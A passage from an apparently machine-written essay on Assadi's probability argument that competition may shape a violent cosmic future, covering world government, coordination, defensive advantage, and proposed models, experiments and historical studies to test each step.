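Assadi offers a way to estimate the chance of an evolutionary future without deciding how closely civilisations resemble animals. It uses the three things that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. In his formula, *P* means "the probability of":

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither of these).

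Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government will arise. If none does, there is a 60% chance that strong coordination will also be missing. If both are missing, there is a 50% chance that defenders will have no strong advantage. Then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. These figures are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate.

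The later probabilities depend on the earlier failures because the same causes may affect all three failures. People who can't form a world government may also be bad at looser kinds of cooperation. For example, the chance of no strong coordination might be 50% overall but 60% if there is no world government. Using 50% in the formula would give 17.5%, which is too low. Defence may have the opposite effect, because a strong defence makes it harder to conquer the world. The absence of a world government is therefore some evidence that defenders have the advantage.

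The formula gives a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three protections are missing. The 21% then covers one way such a future could come about, and any others add to it. For instance, a world government might exist but fail to control competition. If there is a 10% chance of an evolutionary future in the other 79% of cases, the total rises to about 29%.

The 21% figure assumes that competition would determine the future if all three protections were missing. Assadi defends this only by saying that it is hard to see how else an evolutionary future could be prevented. But if there were only a handful of long-lived powers, luck might decide which of them lasted. If we give the assumption only a 60% chance of being true, 21% falls to about 13%, which is the lower bound we should use. The estimate should also be lower if humanity might die out first. A 10% chance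 of that would reduce the original 21% to about 19%.

Assadi's main conclusion is that we can't dismiss an evolutionary future unless we are very confident that at least one of the protections will exist. Three moderately confident judgements can justify that confidence. If someone is 80% sure of each protection, even after the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But it is hard to justify staying 80% sure of strong coordination after learning that people couldn't form a world government.

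We still need analogies to estimate the formula's three probabilities, and history can mislead us here too. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa. That person might have considered only the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. A world government might likewise come from a movement that doesn't exist yet.

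Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated to prevent overfishing in the 1970s without any outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one place every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored one another and enforced the rules themselves. This is evidence that rivals can restrain themselves without a government, but civilisations light-years apart would find it much harder to watch each other.

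### From an evolutionary future to a violent one

Even a reliable estimate of the chance of an evolutionary future wouldn't tell us the chance of violence, because competition can determine the future without force. We also need to know how likely violence is, both in an evolutionary future and in other futures.

Suppose the chance of an evolutionary future is 21%, and 30% of such futures would be mostly violent. Evolutionary futures then add 0.21 × 0.3, or 6.3%, to the overall chance of a mostly violent future. Other futures could be violent too, since a world government might be cruel, or powers might fight for reasons unrelated to competitive pressure. If 10% of these other futures would be mostly violent, they add 0.79 × 0.1, or 7.9%. The total is about 14%, with more than half coming from futures that aren't evolutionary.

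Judging how harmful such a future would be requires another estimate. Assadi notes that competitive success and moral goodness are different properties, although they may often go together. He also points out that the best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one. A future shaped by evolution could then be a great loss compared with what was possible, even if its inhabitants were happy.

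### What evidence would test each step

The next table takes the five steps of the argument from nature and lists what would support or weaken each one.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Result that would count against it | Is it available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Natural selection shapes life | Life on other planets that also adapted through selection | Beings whose traits come from designers instead of differences in survival | Yes for life on Earth, but not for life elsewhere |
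| 2. Selection produces competition | Populations that keep growing until resources run short, even when their members can limit births | Populations that stay well within their resources for many generations | Partly, from human birth rates |
| 3. Competition produces violence | Frequent attacks in historical cases chosen in advance, and weapons that make attack cheap | Rivals that usually trade or avoid each other, even when an attack would be easy | Partly, from history and engineering |
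| 4. Advanced civilisations remain subject to the same process | Models in which selection still favours the fastest spreaders among a few long-lived powers | Models in which luck, policing or strong defence decides the outcome | Yes for models, but not for observations of civilisations |
| 5. The future will be violent and harmful | Agreements that fail whenever cheating pays, and estimates that most future lives would be bad | Agreements that hold against determined cheats, and estimates that most future lives would be good | Partly for agreements, but hardly at all for the quality of future lives |

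Researchers could already build evolutionary models with few, long-lived actors. Most models of selection describe large populations of short-lived individuals, but a galaxy might contain a hundred powers that each last a billion years, which would allow only ten generations in ten billion years. If one type began with half of the powers and had a 1% advantage in each generation, it would end with about 52.5%. Selection could act much faster if powers grew at different rates during their lives, as in the calculation about expansionists. A useful study would therefore vary lifespan, growth, copying errors and losses from war, and report which of them changed the result.

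Such a model could show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real civilisations meet them. Physicists disagree about a similar problem with black holes. Some have built laboratory systems, called "dumb holes", that obey the same equations as their theory of black holes. Radhin Dardashti and colleagues argue that observations of these systems can help confirm predictions about real black holes. Critics reply that nobody knows whether the theory describes real black holes.

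Engineers could improve the estimates of attack and defence without waiting for new technology. Published figures for the size of mirror that a laser would need to attack Andromeda differ by a factor of at least ten million, although a standard formula gives the answer. The most useful estimates would concern neighbouring stars, where the advantage of defence is least certain. Evidence that an attacker using few resources could destroy a neighbour's ability to retaliate would support the third step, while evidence that defences would reliably survive would count against it. Nobody can rule out weapons based on undiscovered physics.

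Commitments are easier to test. Two teams with opposed interests could build a device to enforce an agreement between them, and each could then try to cheat without the other noticing. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So 300 failures in 300 attempts would be good evidence that cheating of that kind rarely succeeds. It would be weaker evidence about future cheaters, who might be much cleverer than the people in the test. An agreement would also have to survive one side becoming far stronger than the other, which a short experiment can't reproduce well.

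Historians could make a fairer comparison by choosing their cases before looking at the outcomes. Freitas listed animals that kill their own kind, and Kropotkin listed animals that help each other, so neither list shows how common the behaviour it describes is. Historians might instead study every recorded first meeting between two societies from 1400 to 1900. For each, they would record whether the societies fought, traded or avoided each other over the next fifty years. They would also record differences in technology, the value of what each side wanted, and whether they could make agreements with each other. If societies often fought even when both could expect heavy losses, the third step would look stronger.

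A few empires would account for many of these meetings, so the cases wouldn't be independent. If *n* cases come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between outcomes in the same group is *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With 200 meetings, 20 for each empire and a correlation of 0.5, this is only about 19. All of them would still involve human beings.

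Discovering another technological civilisation would provide evidence of a kind that none of these studies can. In the example where the forecaster began by treating every share of warlike civilisations as equally likely, counting humanity as warlike raised the average estimate of that share to 67%. A second warlike civilisation would raise it to 75%, while a peaceful one would lower it to 50%.
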